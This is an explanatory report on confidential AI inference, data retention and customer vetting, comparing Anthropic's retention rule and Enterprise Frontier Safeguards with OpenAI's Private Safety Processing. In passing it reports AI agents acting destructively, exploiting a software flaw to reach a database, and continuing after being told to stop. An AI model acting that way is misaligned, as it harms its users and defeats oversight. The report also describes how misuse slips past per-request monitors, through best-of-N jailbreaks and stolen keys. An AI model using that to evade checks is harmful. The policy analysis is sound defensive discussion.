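# Who should get AI inference the provider cannot read: customer vetting and limits by model capability

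## What the provider can and cannot see

Most people who use a large AI model send text over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers and sends back the model's answer. Running a trained model on a user's input to produce an output is called inference, and the company that does this is the provider. In an ordinary service, the provider can read both the input and the output. In provider-blind inference, the provider's staff and ordinary systems cannot read either, even while the model is working on the text.

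Such services already exist. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies with one in production. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, offers one called Model Vault Encrypted. OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it had begun testing its own, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report from the next day, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the testers, the launch date or the price.

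Hospitals and law firms have clear reasons to want AI inference that the provider cannot read. But providers also use customers' text to find people seeking help with breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and a provider that cannot read the text loses much of the evidence it uses to find them. How much it loses depends on the arrangement, and some arrangements that companies sell as private still let the provider's machines read everything.

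### The path of one prompt

When a bank's lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into an AI tool and asks for the riskiest clauses, the bank's software encrypts the prompt before sending it, so anyone watching the network sees scrambled data. This encryption, which shopping websites also use, protects the prompt only in transit.

The prompt is decrypted where it enters the provider's system, and another company may run that entry point. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that it uses a service of the network company Cloudflare for requests to its US and European regional addresses, so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. The prompt then goes to a machine that Anthropic's post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) calls the API server. This server needs readable text because it splits the prompt into tokens, the short fragments that a model works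 with, and handles most of the logic of the request.

An inference server then passes the tokens to accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic, and here too the text has to be readable. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, explains that the computation combines the input with the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and needs the actual values of both. Homomorphic encryption, the usual name for techniques that compute on data while it stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The answer travels back through the same machines and is readable at the same points.

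A provider that can read prompts may also keep copies of them. By default, OpenAI writes abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and results from classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmless or suspicious. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. One of its main interfaces separately stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off, and the machines that run the model may hold encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours.

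Whether the provider can read a prompt during the seconds of processing is a separate question from whether it can read the prompt in the days afterwards. Most privacy promises in the industry cover only the days afterwards.

### Trusted execution environments, attestation and keys

To keep the provider from reading text during processing as well, the model must run somewhere nobody else can read the text. The usual candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Other software cannot read its memory, not even the operating system, which can normally read anything. Engineers also cannot use debugging tools to watch a program run inside it.

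A TEE is of little use if the customer cannot tell what code is running inside it. Attestation is a signed proof from the hardware of what that code is. As the TEE starts up, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and the hardware signs the result. A customer who knows the approved program's fingerprint can check it against the signed one. Somebody who swapped in a different program would need the chip's private key to fake the signature.

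The remaining part is the key server, a service that releases decryption keys only to an environment whose attestation it accepts. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for unlocking a model's weights, the exchange goes like this:

1. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its signed attestation.
2. The key server checks the attestation against what it expects.
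3. If the check succeeds, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
4. Only the TEE holds the matching private key, so only the TEE can open the package. The machines that carry it learn nothing.

A prompt can travel under the same kind of protection, or the customer's own software can do the checking, as in Cohere's encrypted service. According to the service's documentation, *Security Model*, the customer's software verifies the attestation before it sends any data, then encrypts the prompt with keys that the TEE generated and never shares with Cohere. If our bank used this service, the merger agreement would pass through the load balancer, the network and the host machine as ciphertext, which neither the cloud company nor Cohere's support staff could read.

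Inference inside protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), is called confidential inference, but it need not prevent the provider from reading prompts. The hardware can hide the prompts, the weights or both, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims. If the provider decrypts a prompt on arrival and then forwards it to a TEE, the TEE protects the weights against theft, but the provider has already had the prompt in readable form. Anthropic's 2025 sketch is harder to classify. The API server decrypts the prompt, processes it and encrypts it again, and the text then stays unreadable until it reaches a small trusted program next to the accelerators. Whether the provider can read prompts in such a system depends on how well it has sealed the API server, a question Anthropic set aside in its post.

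Attestation shows only which program is running, so a program that copies every prompt into a log will pass if it is the approved program. Somebody other than the provider therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the running program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model's owner builds the program alone, the customer cannot be sure that it contains no function for revealing the data. Cohere addresses this with open code and a build process that outsiders can repeat, although some firmware from the hardware and cloud vendors remains closed. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype on widely available Intel and NVIDIA chips, also aims to let users verify the system without relying on one company that controls every layer.

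Even a well-built system leaves some information visible to the provider. Cohere says an observer can still see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer called. It also says it has not eliminated the risk of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, or of attacks by someone with deep physical access to the machine. The operator can also stop the service at any time. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* concludes that such systems do not give guarantees like those of end-to-end encryption, since users still have to trust the hardware maker, network operators and the abuse-monitoring system, among others.

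### Four arrangements compared

The provider can see the most under ordinary logging. Classifiers can check each request, and the provider can look for misuse in patterns over many requests, sessions or accounts, which is called cross-request monitoring. Staff can open flagged conversations, and investigators can return to them for as long as the logs last. Outsiders can obtain the logs too. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

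Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise to discard prompts and outputs after processing. It does not change the path a prompt takes or the points where it is readable. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks still run under ZDR, but they judge each interaction separately because the text has been discarded before any related request arrives. The one exception is that OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps those that appear to show child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer business customers ZDR on its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have a 30-day retention rule.

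With customer-held records, prompts and outputs stay in storage the customer controls. The provider's automated systems may scan them, but its staff may not read them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are the two main examples. In OpenAI's version, the company receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert, investigates it and may share the text. This arrangement makes it possible again to compare records over time, and the customer's staff read flagged cases instead of the provider's.

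With either ZDR or customer-held records, the provider's ordinary machines still run the model on readable text and its automated checks still work on the content, so neither makes a service provider-blind. They change how long the text is kept and which people may look at it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes Private Intelligence, OpenAI's privacy package for businesses, as having two components: ZDR with Private Safety Processing, and Private Inference. OpenAI would have little reason to build Private Inference if ZDR with Private Safety Processing already kept the text from its systems while the model runs.

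Under provider-blind inference, a safety check can still run, but only inside the TEE as part of the approved program. Anthropic has suggested one version, in which the trusted program would refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier. The provider would learn only what the program releases about a flagged request, which could be a category or nothing. Comparing requests over time is harder, since the program would have to keep a history that only a TEE can open. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and confidential computing can support strong safety checks without routine human access, though he names appeals, incidents and software updates as difficulties. A system like that would combine provider-blind inference with records under the customer's control, so the rows below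 describe each arrangement separately.

| Arrangement | Can the provider check a single request? | Can it compare requests over time? | Can its staff read a flagged case? | Can it investigate afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging | Yes | Yes, while the logs last | Yes | Yes, while the logs last |
| Zero data retention | Yes, automatically, during processing | Not their content | No, apart from suspected child-abuse images | Only from past alerts, account data and what the customer shares |
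| Customer-held records | Yes, automatically | Yes, automatically | No; the customer's staff can | Only with the customer's help |
| Provider-blind inference | Only through a check built into the TEE | Only timing, sizes and similar traces, unless the TEE keeps a history | No, unless the customer shares it | Only from those traces and what the customer shares |

### Restricting by customer, by model or by both

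A provider can limit private service by customer or by model. Limiting it by customer requires customer vetting, which means checking who a customer is and what it does before granting access. The provider can also withhold private service once a model passes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability (in biology or cyberattacks, say) at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

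A provider can both vet customers and limit which models they can use, as OpenAI's terms for zero data retention (ZDR) already do. Customers need OpenAI's approval to get ZDR, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. ZDR and Private Safety Processing do not extend to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, likens OpenAI's Private Inference to Apple's handling of cloud requests to Siri, its voice assistant, but Apple does not require a background check to use Siri.

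There are four common positions on who should get private service. The first is that the provider should keep readable records of all use of its most capable models, whoever the customer is. The second is that only approved organisations should get private service, including on the most capable models. The third is that anyone should be able to use ordinary models privately, but the provider should vet people who want dangerous capabilities. The fourth and most permissive is that everyone should have private inference on any model, without vetting.

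Crossing the two levers gives a grid of four cells, and each position, in its simplest form, allows private service in some of them:

| | Model below the capability threshold | Model above the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer without vetting | Allowed by all except "approved organisations only" | Allowed only by "no vetting" |
| Approved organisation | Allowed by all four | Allowed by all except "readable records" |

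The rows are a simplification, because the provider vets an organisation and not the people who use the model through it. An approved organisation may have thousands of employees, or may build a product that strangers use. OpenAI deals with this by making ZDR customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies.

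## The case for keeping readable records on the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models in its most capable tier, which it calls the Mythos class, on the condition that it would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, whoever the customer was. No other developer has so clearly made privacy depend on the model instead of the customer.

The two models were Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. According to Anthropic's support article *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, they share one underlying model, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic wanted the records from both, so it did not treat Fable 5's safeguards as enough on their own.

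The change affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. Forrester warned corporate buyers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that using a Mythos-class model voids such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

The rule also applied to the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, although on Amazon's and Google's platforms the retained text stays in the cloud company's systems. Retention applies to a workspace, which is a separate area within a company's account, so a firm could turn it on in one workspace to use Fable 5 and keep ZDR everywhere else. The terms for older Claude models did not change.

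Anthropic had been working towards this for some months. It recorded in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that leadership received an internal report on 29 March 2026 about how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 5 May it added that it had begun "a major project" on retention for certain future models, but gave no date.

### What the rule allows Anthropic to do

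Anthropic calls a model that falls under the rule a Covered Model. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic may designate a model when its abilities, in software engineering or cybersecurity for example, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic mentions capability thresholds but gives no score or test that decides whether a model qualifies, so outsiders cannot predict which model will be next. In late November 2026 the list had six entries: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). It included no model from Anthropic's other tiers, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

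Anthropic keeps readable records but restricts staff access to them. It says that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations and that automated systems scan them for signs of harm. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled route, such as after the automated systems have flagged it. Each time they do, the system adds an entry to a log that they cannot change or suppress. Eligible customers can also manage the encryption keys themselves and receive records of who has had access, but everyone else has to trust that Anthropic follows its procedure.

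According to Forrester's summary of the launch terms, Anthropic will not train new Claude models on the retained text or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety.

The 30 days are a minimum, after which the system deletes the text automatically, with some exceptions. When Anthropic first published the support article in June, it said it would keep text longer if the text was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. By October, Anthropic had changed the first condition to text that its automated systems had flagged. That condition is easier to meet, since a program can flag a conversation that nobody investigates. *Covered Models* still had the older condition in late November. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, flagged content can stay on file for up to two years.

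Anthropic's launch announcement promised deletion after 30 days "in almost all cases". A commenter on lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, took this to mean that the company could keep data for as long as it liked, which goes further than the terms do. The commenter made a better point that when a programmer uses an AI agent, the traffic Anthropic keeps can amount to the whole codebase.

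### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Fable 5 already has classifiers that check for dangerous topics while a request is in progress, and the system can pass a suspicious request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues for keeping records because these checks judge one request at a time, and some attacks cannot be detected that way.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. The real-time check misses the variation that works, but someone looking at all the attempts together would immediately recognize the attack. Anthropic makes the same argument about government espionage and data extortion, in which an attacker steals files and threatens to publish them. Each step in these attacks can pass for ordinary technical work on its own.

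Anthropic does not exempt customers it trusts from this record-keeping, because their credentials can be stolen. The arguments so far would allow such an exemption. Suppose a thief copies the access key that our bank's software uses to call the model. The thief's requests arrive under the name of a bank the provider has checked thoroughly, and a request for help mapping the bank's internal network looks like one from its own security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies this case as the one that makes the design worth understanding, because requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually.

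Anthropic wrote in its risk report of 14 August 2026 that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, calls this "the more grounded case" for retention, ahead of the argument about weapons. It is also the part of the case that matters most for the dispute over customer vetting and limits by model capability, because vetting a customer does not stop an attacker who has taken over the account. Anthropic gives no count of such attacks beyond "several", and outsiders cannot check them.

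A trusted customer's own AI agents may also do damage that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, lists agents "autonomously engaging in destructive behavior" among the things the company had seen over the previous months. Vetting the customer does not prevent this either.

The records serve two further purposes. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic expected them to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers strict and admitted that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. To investigate patterns across many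 users, such a system would need records to search.

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that businesses used to zero retention would dislike the rule. The company also said that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Its willingness to accept those risks is some evidence that it believes in the rule, though it could still be wrong about how much the rule helps.

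OpenAI provides better support, because it accepts that safety systems need to connect a user's separate conversations, despite having a commercial interest in disagreeing. In a briefing that Axios reported, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or which security tools might notice. However, OpenAI disputes that the provider's staff need access to the text to connect the two.

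### Where the argument is weaker

Anthropic's explanations support keeping text for some period, but they do little to justify 30 days. Neither its support articles nor its September announcement gives a reason for the number. In an August post on X defending monitoring, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that anomalous activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", The Stack reported. Best-of-N attempts usually come in quick succession, so a window of a day or two would probably catch most of them. Slow espionage campaigns are a better reason to keep text for a month, and perhaps longer.

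The rule also covers the models that could do the most harm, which need not be the models that attackers use. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover and which eligible customers can still use under ZDR. The exception was a case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and that if the records deter attackers, there should be few cases on the models that have them. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

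rud.is accepts the logic of detection and objects to the bargain. Without the AI framing, the blogger argues, this is the ordinary case for keeping logs in any security programme, because a check on single events misses campaigns. But a company normally keeps such logs about itself. Here Anthropic was giving up its customers' preference for privacy to improve its own ability to detect attacks, and the blogger expected highly regulated customers to leave.

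### What the rule cost

Microsoft reacted within a day. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, published on 10 June, reported that Fable 5 was missing from the models available to Microsoft employees in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Microsoft had already begun selling access to it to its own customers. Its employees could still use all the other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. Reuters relayed The Verge's report that Microsoft had told staff its lawyers were reviewing the new terms, and that the main worries were customer data and confidential information. Windows Central explained the concern that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, Microsoft's confidential material might become accessible to a rival during the investigation. All three accounts rely on The Verge's unnamed sources, so they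 are not independent.

Firms in regulated industries had a harder problem because many could not choose to accept the risk. iTnews noted at launch that such firms need to be able to opt out of retention, and called the new condition "potentially controversial". By September, Anthropic conceded that many enterprises, especially regulated ones, "found it difficult to use models with data retention".

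The difficulty was partly administrative. A firm that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and amend its contracts with them, and it has internal rules for storing and auditing the data. Rules also restrict who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's non-public information and a drug company's safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who did the review, not to review itself.

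Willing (2026) went further in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR limits how long and for what purpose a company may keep personal data, but it does not forbid a supplier to hold data for 30 days, so adoption was probably difficult rather than impossible for many of these firms. Neither Willing nor Anthropic says how many firms did not adopt the models for this reason.

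The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a reason other than regulation. The value of its reasoning tests depends on keeping the questions secret, and Anthropic would have kept a copy of them.

Some customers publicly backed the rule. The first version of Anthropic's support article carried endorsements from security leaders, including one from the data company Databricks, but Anthropic had removed them by October.

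A firm could also come under the rule without choosing to. Forrester pointed out that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the model, and advised buyers to write data handling and retention into their supplier contracts. Forrester also observed that the 30-day window lined up with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The link is weak, because the order, as Forrester describes it, sets up a voluntary framework for sharing models before release and has nothing to do with customers' prompts. The ordinary legal exception in Anthropic's terms is a more solid reason for concern, since a court can demand records that have been kept.

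The last cost, which Anthropic had named in its risk report, was that competitors might not follow. Five days after the report came out, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR on its frontier models. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

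### What Anthropic changed, and who is still bound

Anthropic quickly made concessions. On 20 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Douglas wrote that Anthropic would let the monitoring run on infrastructure that customers own. On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system of customer-held records. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

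Anthropic's large customers could probably have persuaded it to make the change even without competition from OpenAI, which very likely affected the timing. Douglas said that Anthropic had been working on the design with more than 100 customers, which it could not have done in a day. Anthropic says the conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

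Most of the original argument still applies under the new system. Records still exist, automated systems still compare them over time, and The Stack expected the 30-day period to remain. Anthropic gave up the claim that it had to hold the records itself. The critics were right that it didn't have to, at least for large businesses that can run their own storage and have staff to review alerts.

The temporary ZDR option is harder to reconcile with the August report. Anthropic had called retention essential, and less than three weeks later it was offering some customers its strongest generally available model with no retained records. Perhaps it judged that a few months of exposure with large, well-known firms was a tolerable risk. That may be sensible, but it means the customer's identity matters, contrary to the original rule. Anthropic's description of the firms it has in mind is also odd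 from a safety point of view, because it mentions privacy or regulatory obligations that make retention by Anthropic difficult but not how well the firms guard their access keys.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it designated both as Covered Models and extended the temporary option to Fable 5.2. The option has never included a Mythos model, contrary to Willing's headline, which says Anthropic also dropped the requirement for Mythos. Anthropic says real-time classifiers still check all traffic under the option, and that it may change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

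In late November 2026, then, the original rule still applied to a large share of the people using these models:

- everyone on a consumer plan
- business customers on Anthropic's standard terms, who never had ZDR
- businesses with ZDR on older models that Anthropic has not accepted for the temporary option or for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards
- approved partners using Mythos 5, 5.1 or 5.2, at least until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them
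- firms that have the temporary option but build Fable into a product for others, unless they have agreed separate terms with Anthropic

Small companies are probably the most exposed group. They may have confidentiality duties as strict as a bank's, but they lack a bank's influence over Anthropic and the staff to run a monitoring system.

### The right OpenAI has kept for itself

OpenAI presented its approach in August as the alternative to mandatory retention, but it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, which lets it retain data too. As of November 2026, the provisions in its developer documentation named no models, so OpenAI could apply them to any model, not only its newest or most capable.

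Under OpenAI's Private Retention, the company keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. For at least two of its APIs, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", the company may keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it.

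| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes under it | Everyone using a Covered Model, unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise | Customers whom OpenAI notifies, for the models it specifies | Customers whom OpenAI notifies, where it sees a need to address severe risk |
| What the company may keep | All prompts and outputs | Customer content, in encrypted logs | Content that classifiers flag |
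| Whether staff may read it | Yes, a few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | No, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Safety Retention gives OpenAI's staff much the same access to a flagged conversation that Anthropic's reviewers have under the 30-day rule. Anthropic applies its rule by model and publicly lists the models covered, while OpenAI decides customer by customer and tells only the customer concerned. Two banks with identical OpenAI contracts could therefore use the same model on different terms without knowing it.

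## The case for private service to approved organisations

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a business use the Fable and Mythos models and keep the 30 days of records itself. OpenAI had previewed its own version, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. Both companies offer roughly the same terms. An approved organisation may keep its text away from the company's staff, even on the strongest models, as long as automated checks continue and the organisation answers for its own users.

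Supporters of this position accept most of what Anthropic argued in June, including that some misuse is visible only across many requests and that somebody therefore has to keep records. They disagree about who should keep those records and who should read the suspicious ones. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's head of information security, described the division of labour in Anthropic's announcement of EFS: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

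Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview. In his view, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to monitor, so they were not choosing between privacy and monitoring. They differed over how much raw text the provider needs on top of the alerts. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia spoke a week before Anthropic announced EFS and moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

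### What approval involves

OpenAI gives zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it has approved, who apply through its sales team and accept additional requirements. An approved customer can choose ZDR or a looser control called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's text out of OpenAI's abuse logs but leaves features that store data switched on. Customers can choose for the whole organisation or project by project.

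In late November OpenAI still listed several interfaces as ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR), including those for files, large batches of requests, agents and fine-tuning (training a model further on the customer's own examples). OpenAI may store what a bank sends through these interfaces even if the bank has ZDR for all the others. In return for ZDR, the customer takes responsibility for its users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

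Anthropic aims EFS at organisations with privacy or regulatory obligations. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts the organisations it considers eligible for the temporary ZDR option, and a business can also request EFS or ZDR through a form. Anthropic warns on the EFS form's page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that applying does not guarantee access. A business that Anthropic turns down can still use Fable under the 30-day rule.

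Neither company explains on these pages what an applicant has to show. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI checks how well a bank guards its access keys, or only that the bank exists and has a compliance department. This is a gap in the position, because approval can justify giving up the provider's access to the text only if it involves meaningful checks.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

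Suppose that Anthropic has accepted our bank, and that its lawyer again pastes a draft merger agreement into a tool, this time one that runs on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's announcement and the press reports on the beta together give this sequence:

1. The model processes the prompt in readable form, and the real-time classifiers check it, as they do for every customer.
2. The system copies the prompt and the answer to storage in the bank's own cloud account, then promptly deletes the temporary copies. The bank has to keep the records for 30 days.
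3. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access.
4. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns that extend over several requests, sessions or accounts.
5. If the software finds one, it creates a report called a Safety Case.
6. The bank's security team collects the Safety Case, reads the conversations it refers to and reports its findings to Anthropic.

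Anthropic says the software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It can also catch the customer's own AI agents exceeding their instructions. Help Net Security's report on the beta, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

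According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a Safety Case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or responses. The security team can fetch it from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into the software that collects the bank's other security alerts. The flagged conversations stay in the bank's account, and the team uses the ID numbers to find them.

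On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the scanning software, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Customers can also use EFS on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service, where Anthropic presumably runs the scans. Anthropic had promised support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, but that support was not ready when the beta opened.

Accounts differ on how often the scans run. Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, attributes a description of "occasional 15-minute scans" to Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models. This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. News' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026) retells the Bloomberg report but says the scans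 run every 15 minutes, which is probably a misreading. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window" of traffic.

The length of that window matters more than how often the scans run. If each scan covers only the last day, even frequent scans may never detect an attacker who spreads the work over two weeks. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic did not say how long the window was. Customers keep the records for 30 days, so the scans could cover a month, but Anthropic has not said that they do.

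In September, Anthropic also described EFS as three separate options that a customer can choose in any combination: its own storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review. On this description, a firm that takes only the first two has not excluded review by Anthropic's staff. Most press coverage treats EFS as a single package, so a buyer who relied on that coverage could fail to select an option it needed.

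### Who can read what under Anthropic's system

The press reports also differ on what Anthropic receives. Help Net Security wrote in September that the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. Metz reported in November that Anthropic also gets an alert, but not the related data. Abdullahi writes that Anthropic gets monitoring metadata.

Anthropic's announcement resolves only part of this. Anthropic promised that flags would go directly to the customer and that EFS would not require review by its employees, but it did not say whether it would learn that a flag existed. Turow's statement addresses that point and is consistent with the announcement. The best reading is that Anthropic knows a case has been opened and has some information about it, but cannot open the conversations.

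The other disagreement is over whether the customer's own staff can read the records. The announcement is clear that the data sits in the customer's account under the customer's access policies, and that the customer's people review what the software finds. Abdullahi lists "no training or human review" among the protections, which could be taken to mean that nobody may look, but the ban on human review applies only to Anthropic and the cloud companies. The bank's staff can read whatever the bank allows, whether or not the software has flagged it.

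Anthropic's staff can no longer read the messages of the lawyer who pasted in the merger agreement, but her employer now has a 30-day archive of everything she asked Claude. This may not surprise her, since many banks already monitor employees' email.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is an overstatement, because EFS requires the customer to keep an archive that automated software reads, while zero data retention does not require the customer to keep anything. A court can also order the bank to hand over the archive. The bank does gain an important protection, since its own lawyers would receive the demand and could contest it.

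### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already ran automated checks on each interaction under ZDR. PSP adds checks across related interactions, which are meant to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate between accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop.

To use PSP with ZDR, a customer must set up storage that it controls and meet further technical requirements listed in a separate OpenAI guide. OpenAI's automated systems process the content in that storage. When they detect a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI decides from the category and severity alone whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate in its own systems and choose to share relevant material in an appeal.

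In August OpenAI said it was developing a second form of storage, which would keep records on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. Private Retention, which OpenAI may impose by withdrawing ZDR for a particular model, resembles that design, but under its terms staff may read the records if the law requires it. That exception is hard to reconcile with the August description, because without a copy of the keys staff could not read the records even under a legal order. Either OpenAI can obtain readable text in some circumstances, or the exception covers only material such as suspected child-abuse images. According to the documentation, the details of Private Retention are in an appendix to OpenAI's technical white paper on PSP. A customer should find out which explanation is correct before agreeing to Private Retention.

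Neither the August announcement nor the data documentation specifies how often the scans run, how much history they cover or how long a customer must keep its records. The documentation also lists ordinary ZDR and ZDR with PSP separately, without identifying which models require PSP. So an approved bank may be using one of OpenAI's strongest models with only the older checks on single interactions. At Anthropic, a customer who wants to use a Covered Model without the company holding the text must use EFS, unless it has the temporary ZDR option.

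OpenAI tested PSP with a small group before its planned September rollout. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that the group included Microsoft and Databricks. Databricks had publicly endorsed Anthropic's retention rule in June, so at least one large firm was willing to work with either arrangement.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Organisations Anthropic accepts, mainly those with privacy or regulatory duties | API and enterprise customers OpenAI approves |
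| Where the records are | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Storage the customer controls; OpenAI's announcement gives no period |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, though the terms of Private Retention leave some doubt |
| What scans the records | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs on Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's automated systems |
| How often | "Occasional 15-minute scans", according to Turow | No figure in OpenAI's announcement |
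| What the customer receives | Harm category, case status and the numbers of flagged conversations | The full alert |
| What the provider receives | An alert without the text, then the customer's report | The alert's category and severity |
| Who reads flagged text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
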